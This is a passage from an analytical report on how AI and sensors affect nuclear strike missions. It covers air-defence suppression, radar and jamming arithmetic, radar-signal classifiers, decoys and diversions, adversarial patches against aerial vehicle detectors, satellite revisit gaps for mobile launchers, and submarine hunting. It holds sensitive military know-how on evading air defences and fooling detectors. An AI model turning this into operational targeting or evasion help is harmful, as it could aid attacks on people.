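An integrated air defence system connects radars, missile launchers and command posts, so that a missile crew can prepare for an aircraft its own radar has not yet detected. Search radars sweep a wide area and report roughly where aircraft are. A command post combines these reports, decides which aircraft are hostile and assigns each to a battery. The battery's tracking radar then holds a narrow beam on the aircraft and measures its position accurately enough to guide a missile. The launchers are usually on trucks some distance from the radar. Many systems also include sensors that transmit nothing, such as infrared cameras and receivers that locate an aircraft by its radio and radar signals.

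An attacker can break this chain in several places. A battery that gets no reports from search radars must search with its own radar, which gives away its position. If the command links fail, crews can still fire, but two batteries may shoot at the same aircraft while nobody shoots at another. If the tracking radar fails, the launchers beside it are mostly useless, even though they are undamaged.

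Suppression can be temporary, whereas destruction permanently removes parts of an air defence system. An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's transmissions, can do either. According to JED's *I Feel the Need, the Need for SEAD* (2024), some organisations, including the US Air Force, use a separate term for the lethal part of the work, destruction of enemy air defences (DEAD).

### A corridor for half an hour

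The US Air Force defines air superiority as enough control of the air to operate "at a given time and place without prohibitive interference" (quoted in Roza, 2026, *What the Iran war is teaching the US about air superiority*). A conventional air campaign needs that control for weeks, because its aircraft return to the same area every day. *An MDO Approach to NATO’s Counter-IADS Strategy*, from JAPCC, a military air-power centre that advises NATO, therefore calls for continuous, adaptive suppression.

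A nuclear-armed aircraft may need control of the air for only one mission, along one route. At 900 km/h, it crosses 300 km of defended territory in 20 minutes. If it flies straight over a battery with a range of 100 km, it is within reach for about 13 minutes. The supporting forces have to keep the batteries along that route ineffective for perhaps half an hour, and again for the return flight, but they do not need to suppress the rest of the country's defences.

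Temporary methods may therefore be enough. But a nuclear mission may have only one or two aircraft and a fixed time, whereas a conventional campaign can lose an aircraft and send another the next day, and its planners learn from each day's losses where the remaining batteries are. If the nuclear mission comes early in a war, its planners have to rely on peacetime intelligence about defences that have probably moved.

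### Echoes, jamming and distance

A radar pulse spreads out as it travels, so its strength falls with the square of the distance. The small part that bounces off an aircraft spreads out again on the way back. The power that returns to the radar is

P = P₀ G² λ² σ / ((4π)³ R⁴),

where P₀ is the transmitted power, G measures how strongly the antenna concentrates it in one direction, λ is the wavelength and R is the distance. The radar cross-section, σ, expresses how large the aircraft appears to the radar.

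Because a radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, detection range grows only with the fourth root of the aircraft's radar cross-section. If a radar detects an ordinary fighter at 200 km, it detects an aircraft with a sixteenth of the fighter's cross-section at 100 km, and one with a ten-thousandth at 20 km. Stealth therefore shrinks the area that each radar covers and opens gaps between radars, but a radar can still detect a stealthy aircraft that flies close enough.

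A jammer's signal travels only one way, so it weakens with the square of distance. When an aircraft jamming a radar to protect itself halves its distance from the radar, the jamming at the radar becomes four times stronger, but the echo becomes sixteen times stronger. At the burn-through range, the echo becomes strong enough for the radar to detect the aircraft despite the jamming. This range is proportional to the square root of the ratio of σ, the aircraft's radar cross-section, to the jammer's power. If the range is 40 km, quadrupling only the jammer's power reduces it to 20 km, and making only the cross-section sixteen times smaller reduces it to 10 km. Stealth and jamming therefore work well together. Bronk (2025) makes this point about the F-35 in *Airborne Electromagnetic Warfare in NATO*.

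A separate jamming aircraft can also protect the strike. It usually stands off, outside the range of the missiles, but its signal is then weak when it reaches the radar. Moving the jammer from 200 km to 20 km from the radar makes the jamming 100 times stronger and cuts the burn-through range for the strike aircraft to about a third. The jammer also needs to be roughly in line with the aircraft it protects, because a radar antenna receives best along its main beam and modern radars are good at rejecting signals from the side. Bronk expects both problems to favour stand-in jammers, which fly close to the radar and are often uncrewed.

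The simple formulas assume that the jammer transmits on the right frequency, but many modern radars change frequency rapidly. If a radar jumps unpredictably among ten frequencies, a jammer that floods all ten with noise puts only a tenth of its power on the one in use. The 40 km burn-through range then grows to about 126 km. Sdrakas (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, describes Russia's airborne jamming over Ukraine as brute force that fails against such radars. A jammer can instead record the radar's pulses and send back altered copies, which make the radar show an aircraft in the wrong position. This method uses less power but requires detailed knowledge of the radar's signal.

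### Recognising a radar by its pulses

Receivers on a combat aircraft measure the frequency, length and timing of incoming pulses, and software compares the pattern with a stored library of known radars. Bronk explains that an entry for an old analogue radar could stay useful for years. Crews can now reprogram many Russian and Chinese radars through a USB connection, so their entries go out of date much faster.

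American F-35s encountered this problem on NATO's eastern border in early 2022. Their commander said the aircraft failed to identify a battery of S-300s, Russian long-range air-defence missiles, although intelligence had already identified it. The battery's crew was probably using a war mode, a signal pattern held back in peacetime, that NATO had never recorded. The F-35s still recorded and located the signal, which let specialists match it to a known site. In a war, pilots might encounter a new mode from a battery whose site is not already known.

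Machine learning already helps analysts on the ground update the libraries. Algorithms can remove known signals from a large recording and leave the few unfamiliar ones for an analyst. Bronk reports that the Royal Air Force used fairly simple tools of this kind to analyse data from one of its frontline aircraft types over 210 times as fast as before. That figure doesn't show how many new signals the tools missed. The updates must also reach the aircraft. The US Air Force sent one to an F-16 in flight in 2021, but only in a test. Sdrakas (2026), in *Why NATO Needs a Federated EW Cloud Architecture*, argues that NATO has plenty of signal data but struggles to process, release and share it quickly enough.

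Classifying a signal during the mission is harder. Researchers describe how strong the signal is relative to the noise with a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. At 0 dB the signal and the noise are equally strong, at +6 dB the signal is about four times stronger, and at −10 dB the noise is ten times stronger. An aircraft in a radar's main beam receives a strong signal, because the pulse has travelled only one way. Results at low ratios matter more for radars that are distant or pointing elsewhere.

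In *AIMC-Spec*, Cocks, Dreo and colleagues (2026) built a public dataset of simulated radar pulses with 30 kinds of modulation (the pattern of frequency or phase changes within a pulse). They rebuilt five published neural networks and tested them at signal-to-noise ratios from −6 to +6 dB. The best identified the modulation correctly 57 per cent of the time at −6 dB and 74 per cent at +6 dB. On the 15 frequency-based kinds alone, it reached 81 and 91 per cent. The networks had done far better in their original studies, each of which used private data with fewer kinds of modulation.

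| Network | Accuracy in its original study | Average accuracy on AIMC-Spec, 30 types |
|---|---|---|
| LDC-Unet | 91% at −10 dB, 12 types | 67% |
| ViT | over 92% at −16 dB, 6 types | 61% |
| LPI-Net | 99% at 0 dB, 13 types | 60% |
| CDAE-DCNN | over 95% at −9 dB, 12 types | 53% |
| STFT-CNN | 97% at −6 dB, 6 types | 33% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks, because thirty types are harder to tell apart than six, and Cocks and colleagues gave every network the same kind of input picture instead of the one its designers had chosen. But their simulation contains only even, random noise, while a real receiver also picks up reflections from the ground and pulses from other radars. Accuracy above 90 per cent on a private dataset is weak evidence of how well a classifier would perform over defended territory.

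A classifier that must always choose a known type will mislabel a new radar mode. In *ELC*, a study with funding from Britain's defence laboratory, Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026) built a network that can decline to answer when it is uncertain. They tested it on two simulated radar datasets, each with five signal types, from −20 to +18 dB. When the network answered for 80 per cent of the pulses, its accuracy was 95.0 per cent on one dataset and 99.7 per cent on the other, compared with about 86 and 95 per cent when it answered for every pulse. On the harder dataset, it still mislabelled about 40 of every 1,000 pulses and gave no answer for 200.

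Rabie and colleagues also showed that the network can learn new signals without forgetting old ones, but it needs examples to train on. They did not test whether it would label a mode as unknown if that mode was missing from its training. Cocks and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Qu, Xu and Ji that addressed unknown radar signals and reported 88 per cent accuracy at −10 dB across 14 types of private data. Even a correct answer of "unknown" has limited value to a pilot, who needs to know which missile the radar guides and that missile's range.

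Some researchers try to recognise individual transmitters by tiny manufacturing differences. Doing so could reveal that a particular battery has moved. In Rabie and colleagues' tests on radios of identical make, the network chose among five at a time and was 77 per cent accurate, while a rival version was 83 per cent accurate. *BladeSEI* (2026) provides recordings of 12 small radios that imitate radar pulses, with example tests from 0 to 30 dB. Those tests take both training and test pulses from a single recording session, so a model could do well by learning the conditions of that session. Identifying a transmitter on another day is a harder test.

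### Jamming that adapts during the encounter

Cognitive electronic warfare attempts to analyse an unfamiliar signal and choose a jamming response within moments, without waiting for an update to the library of known signals. A program estimates what the radar is doing, transmits a response, measures how the radar's signal changes and adjusts. This resembles reinforcement learning, except that the program has no access to the enemy operator's screen and must estimate its reward from the radar's behaviour. If a tracking radar goes back to searching, the jamming may have worked, or the crew may have picked another target.

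A jammer also has little time to experiment. If it has 50 possible responses and needs two seconds to judge each, trying them all takes 100 seconds, during which a missile flying at one kilometre per second covers 100 km. The program must therefore do most of its learning beforehand in a simulator, and what it learns will reflect any mistakes the simulator's designers made about the radar.

Bronk calls cognitive electronic warfare the "holy grail" of the field but sees major obstacles to deploying it reliably at scale, though the US Air Force's 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing has reportedly made progress with some of the techniques. One obstacle is the danger to friendly forces. Allied aircraft may treat any signal missing from their libraries as possibly hostile, and a jammer that invents signals during the mission would emit signals those libraries lack. The danger would be greatest in missions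 like those NATO rehearses, where aircraft from many countries fly on a tight schedule.

Public results for a learning jammer against an operational radar are hard to find, which is unsurprising given the secrecy of such work. Much of the open research trains the radar instead. In *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments Based on Cross-Modal Fusion* (2025), a simulated radar uses reinforcement learning to choose its waveform against a jammer that rotates among three kinds of jamming. *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* (2026) drops the assumption that the radar knows the jammer's strategy in advance. In *A Fast Anti-Jamming Cognitive Radar Deployment Algorithm Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Cai, Han and colleagues train a network to decide where to place radars under enemy jamming. Some of these researchers work for China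 Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company.

*From Simulation to Semi-Physical Validation* points out that many studies in this field assume the jammer follows a fixed strategy, so the radar learns to beat an opponent that never reacts. A real jammer would adapt, and the radar's measured advantage could disappear quickly. The same objection applies to a jammer trained against a fixed radar, so neither side can safely assume that machine learning favours it.

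### Launchers and uncrewed aircraft

A missile battery is easier to recognise in images than a lone truck, because its radar, launchers and command vehicle stand near one another. Operators can also use its radar signal to decide where to point a drone or satellite. But a model trained to recognise batteries from the side could still miss one seen from above, a view on which the detector trained on pictures of Aegis warships also did worse.

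Once the attacker has located the radars, uncrewed aircraft can carry jammers closer to them than most commanders would send a crew. The United States already fields the MALD-J, a small, expendable air-launched vehicle that serves as both jammer and decoy. *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) describes wreckage found in September 2026 as the clearest evidence so far that American forces use the MALD family over Iran. Britain has developed a jamming version of its SPEAR missile but had not committed to buying it when Bronk wrote in March 2025. He said European work on cheaper jammers that could circle over enemy territory for long periods was largely experimental.

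Coordinating several of these aircraft is a planning problem. A planner can assign six jammers to four radars in 4⁶ = 4,096 ways. If the planner may change the assignment at five moments during the mission, there are over a billion billion possible plans. Reinforcement learning or conventional optimisation can look for a good plan without checking them all, and RAND has tried reinforcement learning on a simulated strike, which the section on mission planning describes. In flight, jamming may also cut the links between the uncrewed aircraft. Each then has to act on old information about what the others are doing, and two may jam the same radar while another radar is free to track the strike.

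In June 2025, Israel attacked Iranian air defences with drones and missiles launched from hidden bases inside Iran. CSIS's *Air Superiority in the Twenty-First Century* describes these attacks as central to Israel's success, because a long-range battery has little protection against a swarm launched nearby. The attacks depended on infiltration and surprise, and they provide no evidence about how well machine learning can coordinate such attacks.

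### Radars that switch off or move

A signal classifier cannot recognise a radar that is not transmitting. CSIS reports that Ukrainian crews defeated Russian anti-radiation missiles by "blinking" their radars on and off, which deprived the missiles of a steady signal. Although some missiles can store the signal's location, the crew can drive the radar away. Image analysis may still find a silent battery, but it has the same problems with outdated locations and false alarms as the search for missile launchers.

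A defender who keeps a radar off leaves the corridor open. The attacker is in more danger when the radar crew follows an aircraft through reports from other sensors and switches the radar on only when the aircraft is close. By then the aircraft may be inside the burn-through range, and its equipment has seconds to identify the radar and respond.

Iran may have used other sensors in this way. Business Standard's *Iran may have used cheap drones to target US F-15 fighter jet* (2026) reports that several drones may have tracked the American F-15E that Iran shot down on 3 April. Earlier accounts blamed a shoulder-fired missile. Phoenix Television's *伊媒公开击落美军F15战机视频* (2026) reports that Iranian media later claimed an air defence system had hit the aircraft at 30,000 feet. That claim comes from one side in the war, and the cause is still disputed.

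Better recognition of radar signals would not warn pilots of heat-seeking missiles, which need no radar. Anti-aircraft guns also do not need it. Both work mainly at low altitude, where pilots often fly to avoid radar. The Royal Australian Air Force's *Middle Power Offensive Air Operations* recounts that in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Egyptian and Syrian missiles forced Israeli aircraft down into the range of guns, and Israel lost 109 aircraft to missiles and guns together. According to an official American review cited by Roza, two-thirds of the US Air Force aircraft shot down in the 1991 Gulf War were below 12,000 feet.

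### Suppression in Ukraine and Iran

Russia opened its 2022 invasion of Ukraine with a large attack on air defences. CSIS counts more than 100 such targets in the first 72 hours and estimates that Russia hit over 75 per cent of Ukraine's air-defence sites within days, but destroyed little. Many missiles landed where batteries had stood hours, or in some cases years, earlier. Russian staffs drew up targeting plans only every 24 hours and appear to have assumed that every strike had succeeded. By about 3 March, a week into the war, Ukraine's batteries had recovered. By early April Russia had effectively stopped trying to penetrate Ukrainian airspace. RUSI's *Getting Serious About SEAD* notes that Ukraine could not suppress Russia's defences either.

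That was a failure for a conventional air campaign, but a nuclear planner might judge it differently, because suppression that wears off after a few days would still leave ample time for a single nuclear strike. In the first three days, Russia landed a 34-helicopter assault near Kyiv and flew sorties up to 300 km into Ukraine. However, it also lost several combat aircraft in those weeks, and planners who depend on one bomber cannot average such losses over many sorties.

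Israel did much better in June 2025. It announced air superiority over Iran on the fourth day and lost no crewed aircraft in 12 days. Iran's air defences were older and poorly integrated, and Israel had spent months assembling and updating its target list. Israel also killed senior Iranian commanders in the opening hours, which probably paralysed a centralised system. These advantages make the campaign a poor guide to a strike on Russia or China.

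The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was a longer test. The Cipher Brief's *Iran Exposed a New Reality for U.S. Air Power* says that Iran's air defences fell in four days, after cyber, space and electronic attacks had blinded and deceived them. Ifri's *Fury from the Skies*, a French study of the first 40 days and nearly 19,000 sorties, more cautiously concludes that the coalition achieved only conditional air superiority, limited to certain altitudes and dependent on constant suppression, even though two earlier rounds of attacks had already damaged Iran's defences. In September, Newdick and Rogoway still thought that the United States and Israel needed to watch the damaged system closely.

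Aircraft losses support the cautious reading. *US aircraft lost or damaged in Iran war nearly doubles* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the US Congressional Research Service counts 81 American aircraft lost or damaged since the war began, but this total covers all causes and includes jets that Iran damaged on a base in Jordan. Roza's count is more relevant because it covers aircraft that Iran shot down, which by early September included 45 MQ-9 drones, an F-15E and an A-10 attack jet. The MQ-9 is slow and spends hours over its target area, so its losses are weak evidence of the risk to a fast aircraft making a single pass. The loss of the two crewed jets shows that some risk remained even after the main defences had collapsed.

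Ifri lists AI-assisted targeting among Israel's strengths, along with a much higher rate of sorties and longer-range weapons. Because Israel had all these advantages at once, it is unclear how much the software contributed. The clearest lesson from the wars is that Russia's 24-hour targeting cycle was too slow to hit batteries that moved. Software that shortens the time from detection to strike would help with this even if it recognised targets no better than a human analyst.

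### Europe's reliance on American jammers

Bronk finds that almost all of NATO's airborne support jamming comes from the US Navy's EA-18G Growlers, jets with powerful jamming pods. The US Air Force adds a few larger aircraft that mainly disrupt communications. German and Italian Tornados can find and attack radars, and most modern European fighters can jam to protect themselves, but none can shield a whole formation as a Growler does. Demand for Growlers already exceeds supply, and Bronk thinks they are among the US forces most likely to be missing from Europe during a crisis in the Pacific.

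Europe also depends on the United States for much of the signals intelligence that jammers and classifiers need. Chadwick (2025), in *Skybound scanners*, counts just 11 operational signals-intelligence aircraft among European NATO members. Better classifiers cannot make up for missing recordings. France, Britain and Sweden have some ability to collect signals and update their aircraft themselves, but many smaller air forces rely on updates from the United States or the manufacturer.

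The shortage extends to weapons and training. In 2023, RUSI's *Regenerating Warfighting Credibility for European NATO Air Forces* concluded that no European NATO air force had the expertise or the munitions to suppress air defences at scale. Two years later, RUSI's *Rebalancing European Joint Fires to Deter Russia* predicted that they would still struggle against dense Russian defences without large-scale American help.

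Several countries are trying to fill the gap. Italy has ordered two EA-37B jamming aircraft, which should enter service by the late 2020s. Germany plans to have a Eurofighter for attacking air defences by 2030, but a version that can jam to protect other aircraft will not be ready before the early 2030s. Wall's *NATO Charges Up Airborne Electronic Attack Capabilities* names the A400M transport as a candidate for a separate German stand-off jammer. Until such aircraft arrive, a European nuclear mission without American help would have to rely mainly on its fighters' own jammers and, in France's case, on a missile that lets the pilot turn back before reaching the innermost defences.

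## Diversions, decoys and deception

An air force that cannot jam or destroy every battery on a route can try to draw the defenders away or make them fire at the wrong object. A diversion is a real operation that pulls forces or attention away from the main one. A decoy is a false target, such as an inflatable launcher or a small drone with a bomber's radar echo. Concealment, such as netting, radio silence or a tunnel, keeps the enemy from noticing the real target.

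A diversion draws interceptors away from a nuclear-armed aircraft to another part of the border. Decoys make air-defence batteries use up missiles and tempt crews to switch on radars that had been silent. During the Cold War, American B-52s carried the Quail, a small jet-powered decoy that looked like a B-52 on radar. Concealment gives the defender less warning of an attack. The country under attack can also set out dummy launchers to attract warheads and hide its real launchers so that they survive.

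Decoys help less when the other side can recognise them. Suppose a bomber flies with nine decoys and a battery has time to fire at four of the ten objects. If the crew cannot tell them apart, the chance that it fires at the bomber is 0.4. Suppose the crew then gets a classifier that recognises the bomber 90 per cent of the time and mistakes each decoy for a bomber 30 per cent of the time. If the crew fires first at whatever the classifier labels a bomber, the chance rises to about 0.85. If better decoys fool the classifier 80 per cent of the time, the chance falls to 0.45.

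### The bombers that flew west

In June 2025 American B-2 bombers attacked Iranian nuclear sites in Operation Midnight Hammer. According to General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, part of the bomber force flew west over the Pacific while seven B-2s flew east for 18 hours with little radio traffic and several refuellings (The Aviationist, 2025). Caine called the westbound group a decoy, but the aircraft were real, so in the terms used here it was a diversion. Very few planners and leaders knew about it.

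The diversion worked partly through public flight-tracking data. Capaccio's *Decoy stealth bombers and Tomahawk missiles* recounts that people spotted the westbound bombers in these data and thought they were meant to press Iran to negotiate. Reuters' *US bombing of Iran started with a fake-out* (2025) reports that experts thought the bombers might be moving to Guam ahead of a possible strike. The data were accurate, and more data of this kind would not have corrected the mistake.

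Diversions tie up real forces. Rogoway (2025), in *B-2 Used As Decoy For Iran Strike Mission Is Stuck In Hawaii*, describes a large number of tankers positioned along the Pacific route, and one of the decoy bombers had to land in Hawaii and stayed there. An air force short of tankers could not mount such a diversion. It is unclear how much the diversion contributed, since Israel had already suppressed much of Iran's air defence and the seven attacking bombers might have got through without it. In a nuclear mission, planners would also have to consider that the enemy might mistake the feint for the real attack.

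### What machine learning offers the deceiver

A program could simulate the defenders' reaction to many possible feints and pick the one that draws away the most interceptors. Suppose a strike has a 0.8 chance of getting through if the interceptors are elsewhere and 0.5 if they are on its route. If the defenders choose between two routes at random, the average chance is 0.65. A feint that draws the interceptors away eight times in ten raises it to 0.74. But if the defenders recognize the feint and guard the right route eight times in ten, the chance is only 0.56, which is worse than with no feint. The program needs examples of how the defenders react, and few are available in peacetime.

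Machine learning could also make decoys more convincing. Software trained on recordings of real bombers could give a drone a plausible speed, route and pattern of radio signals. Similar software could schedule a dummy launcher's movements to resemble a real patrol. The side using the decoys can train its own detector, test the dummies against it and improve any that it classifies as fake.

Image generators have made false data easy to produce. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* cites a New York Times count of more than 110 AI-made images and videos in the first two weeks of the 2026 Iran war. Dawn's *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* shows a fake image, posted by an Iranian news outlet, of a devastated American base in Qatar. Another fake purported to show that American and Israeli jets had bombed a decoy,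 the painted outline of an aircraft, while Iran moved the real ones.

These forgeries were aimed at the public and were fairly crude. The image of the painted aircraft had gibberish coordinates, and SEE Check's *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI* points out that the jets were identical, too large for the nearby buildings and unnaturally sharp. A military with its own satellites would be hard to fool this way because it knows where its images come from. A government that buys its images is more vulnerable. In FAS's *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery*, an analyst recalls that a Dutch company sold the organisation a doctored image of Volkel, the Dutch air base where most public estimates place American nuclear bombs. The analyst worries more that people who know any image could be fake will stop believing genuine ones.

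### Catching a fake

A decoy has to match the real object in every way the enemy can measure. An inflatable launcher may look right in a photograph but give off no engine heat and return the wrong radar echo. The obvious defence against decoys is therefore to compare readings from different types of sensor.

The earlier example of 100 launchers among a million vehicles shows how much the choice of sensor matters. After two independent checks, 47 per cent of the reports were correct. If the country adds 200 dummies that look real to both sensors, the share falls to 24 per cent. A third sensor that the dummies also fool raises it to only 33 per cent, because it eliminates ordinary lorries but leaves the dummies. If the third sensor instead rejects dummies as reliably as it rejects lorries, the share rises to 97 per cent.

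A model can also learn a force's routine and flag departures from it, such as a launcher that no fuel truck ever visits, which may be a decoy. This works best with months of peacetime observation. In a crisis, real units also behave unusually, and a force that expects this check can send fuel trucks to its decoys.

### Inputs that make a model err

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a model err. The alteration may mean nothing to a person. In the physical world, it is often a printed pattern on or near the object, which the attacker finds by searching for whatever lowers the model's score. Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns a mistake.

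Poisoning requires access to the training data, which is easier to get when developers collect the data from public websites. Anyone could have posted a set of warship pictures like Zhousidun with the labeling boxes in the wrong places. A country can also influence an opponent's training data without using a computer, by giving its launchers a distinctive appearance in peacetime and changing it in war. The experiments that follow all concern adversarial examples.

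Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, carried out one of the first real-world tests of adversarial patterns viewed from above. With full knowledge of the detector, they put printed patterns on or around three cars and filmed them from a building at 40 m and a drone at 60 m. The detector's average confidence that a car was present fell by 25 to 80 per cent, depending on the car, the light and the pattern's position (the paper's text gives a maximum of 85 per cent, but its table does not). In one case the score dropped from 0.91 to 0.29, which hides the car if the alarm threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.25. A searcher who suspects such patterns can therefore choose the lower threshold.

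Patterns that did well on a computer did worse outdoors. When Du and colleagues pasted a pattern around the car in images, it cut the detector's confidence by 81 per cent. On two real cars, the cuts were only 57 and 25 per cent. Random patterns pasted into the same images cut confidence by 22 to 29 per cent, so some of the effect came from adding clutter. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) repeated the computer tests. The detector's precision score fell from 56 per cent to between 6 and 11 per cent with the main set of patterns, and to between 20 and 40 per cent with random ones. The paper's table of outdoor results reprints the 2021 measurements, so it adds no new field evidence.

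The patterns can also give the vehicle away. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, made 24 of them and trained a second model to detect them. In digital tests, the patterns were on average 24 per cent more detectable than the vehicles they were meant to hide. The second model missed two black-and-white patterns, probably because it had been trained on coloured ones. Such defences usually struggle with tricks that the defender has not already seen.

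Radar is harder to test, and *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) states that nobody has yet physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on radar image recognition. In its simulations, metal reflectors around a military vehicle made the model misidentify it 69.1 per cent of the time when the attacker did not know the radar's viewing angle, and up to 99.2 per cent when the angle was known. Randomly placed reflectors caused misidentification 7.4 per cent of the time. A misidentified vehicle may still be noticed, because the reflectors show up as bright points that could draw an analyst's attention. The simulated arrangement also has to be redone if the vehicle moves relative to the reflectors, which is a serious drawback for a mobile launcher.

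### Unknown models and second sensors

An attacker rarely knows which model the enemy uses, so they usually design the pattern against another model and hope it also works against the enemy's.

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CDUPatch*, tested this on drone images of vehicles, using detectors that combine visible light and infrared. The *CDUPatch* team includes researchers from the Chinese Academy of Military Science. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VFACamou*, did the same with drone images of people, using visible light only. The figures below are from digital tests and show the share of targets that the detector missed, either because of the pattern or while the person wore it.

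| Experiment | Detector known | Detector unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues, vehicles | 58–70% | 45–57% |
| Yan and colleagues, first pattern | 93% | 40–96% |
| Yan and colleagues, second pattern | 67% | 14–79% |

An attack usually works less well when the attacker does not know the detector, but how much less is unpredictable. The second pattern's success rate ranged from about one in seven to nearly four in five, and an attacker in a real war would not know in advance which to expect. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that vehicle detection fell by at least 47.1 per cent on models its designers had not used, although its physical test consisted of projected images. The detectors in these studies are small and public. Long and colleagues found that the newest detector in one family was the hardest to fool, which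 suggests that the figures may overstate the danger to current military systems.

Adding an infrared sensor defeats many patterns designed for ordinary cameras. In Long and colleagues' tests against combined detectors, a visible-light pattern succeeded 22 to 33 per cent of the time, while their own pattern, designed for both sensors, succeeded 58 to 70 per cent of the time. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023) had already reported success rates of 73 and 69 per cent against two detectors, using a single pattern for both sensors. Long and colleagues also flew drones over patterned cars, which stayed undetected at distances up to roughly 90 or 100 m. Surveillance satellites are several hundred kilometres away, so those flights are better evidence about drones than about satellites.

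A network that combines data from several sensors can still be vulnerable to attack. In *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2020) attacked a network that merges visible and thermal images, and its performance degraded even when they altered the data from only one sensor.

When a seeker uses separate detectors, the result depends on how it treats disagreements between them. Suppose a pattern hides a launcher from a camera 60 per cent of the time and from an infrared sensor 20 per cent of the time, independently. The launcher escapes detection 12 per cent of the time if either sensor can raise the alarm, and 68 per cent of the time if both must agree. Requiring agreement reduces false alarms and exposes poor decoys, but it makes real launchers easier to hide.

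### Geist's argument about the fog of war

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in the book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that computers cannot be relied on to lift the fog of war, and that AI may thicken it. A review by Karadeniz (2025), also titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes the book's idea of "fog-of-war machines", which are systems of deception that combine deepfakes, false signals and radar deception.

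Lin (2025), in a review also titled *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, gives two reasons for the argument. One is that some of the data are false. To decide which reports to ignore, an analyst needs a theory of who might be lying and how. The analyst can't get that theory from the reports, because any report that seemed to confirm it might also be false. The westbound B-2s are an example of this problem.

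The other reason is computational. If each of 20 objects may be real or fake, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) possible pictures of the battlefield, and with 100 objects there are about 10³⁰. New data rule out some of these pictures but must also be reconciled with everything already known, and in the worst case this work grows too fast for any computer to handle.

Lin, who admires the book, adds that the worst case may never arise in practice and that an approximate answer can take much less computation. That weakens the computational argument considerably, since software can often judge most objects one at a time without comparing every possible picture. However, the tolerable error depends on the task, because a program that correctly locates most of the enemy's batteries may be good enough to route a bomber, while a disarming strike fails if it misses even some of the launchers. The argument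 about false data is stronger, because a faster computer does not help if the deceiver controls what the sensors detect.

Others expect the seeker to win. Lin quotes Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control negotiator, who thinks ubiquitous sensors and big data analysis are making retaliatory forces vulnerable. Paul Bracken, who wrote *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, expects a "synergistic effect" from fusing data from many kinds of sensor. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist with writers who think AI could make a disarming strike possible.

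Lin replies that any nuclear power would respond with countermeasures while this happened. Air forces answered radar with jamming, strips of foil and low flying, and missile forces answered missile defences with multiple warheads and decoys. The hider can also test countermeasures on its own launchers, while the seeker must plan without having seen those countermeasures. That advantage is limited because the hider does not know the seeker's model, and the experiments above show how uncertain it is that a trick will work without that knowledge.

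### When there are more satellites than gaps

Cheap satellites are the best argument for the seeker. Lemeire and colleagues count 48 radar satellites for ICEYE alone in mid-2025. Suppose a launcher needs 15 minutes to drive from one shelter to the next and its crew knows when every satellite passes. If the passes come at random, averaging n per hour, the number of gaps per hour that are long enough is

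n e^(−n/4).

At 2.5 passes an hour, or one every 24 minutes, the crew gets about 1.3 gaps an hour that are long enough to move in. Four times as many satellites reduce that only to 0.8, so a crew with good scheduling software could still move most hours. With twelve times as many, a long enough gap comes about once in 60 hours. Adding satellites therefore makes little difference at first but a large difference later. A seeker who spaced the satellites evenly would need far fewer, because one pass every 15 minutes would close the gaps.

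At that point the hider has to keep its launchers in the shelters or rely on dummies. Dummies can be worthwhile because the attacker must target each one it cannot rule out. In the earlier example, an attacker needed seven nuclear warheads for each launcher confined to a single road, so each such dummy would require another seven. But if a country brings out its dummies only in a crisis, the enemy may already know from years of satellite images which garrisons the real launchers leave from.

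Geist's view, like the case against tracking launchers, is stronger for a large, well-run force than for a small one. None of the published experiments tested a nuclear launcher against a military detector, so they cannot settle how far AI shifts the balance.

Deception of this kind can make a nuclear force safer. Horowitz (2026) suggests that states with more confidence in their second-strike capability are less likely to integrate AI in ways that raise the risk of escalation at machine speed. A government that trusts its hidden launchers to survive has less reason to automate its response or fire early. This benefit depends on the government believing that its launchers are well hidden, and that belief is hard to test without knowing what the enemy can see.

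## Tracking and protecting submarines

Radar waves hardly penetrate seawater and light fades quickly with depth, so the satellites that search for missile launchers on land are of little use against a submarine that stays deep. Sound travels much farther under water, so navies look for submarines mainly by listening.

Attack submarines, which carry torpedoes and usually conventional missiles, are the main submarine hunters. They can clear pursuers away from their own side's ballistic missile submarines or search for the enemy's, but clearing pursuers is considerably easier.

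### Protecting one's own and finding the enemy's

A navy can route its own missile submarine past friendly sensors, so that any submarine following it must pass them too. Cold War analysts called this search for followers "delousing". Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, points out that it takes little effort because the pursuer comes to the searcher. In the 1970s the CIA judged that the Soviet navy considered trailing Western missile submarines unworkable, partly because it expected Western navies to delouse them thoroughly.

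A navy hunting an enemy's missile submarines can wait outside a port and follow each one as it leaves, or it can search the open sea. The first method exposes the hunting forces to the defender's sensors.

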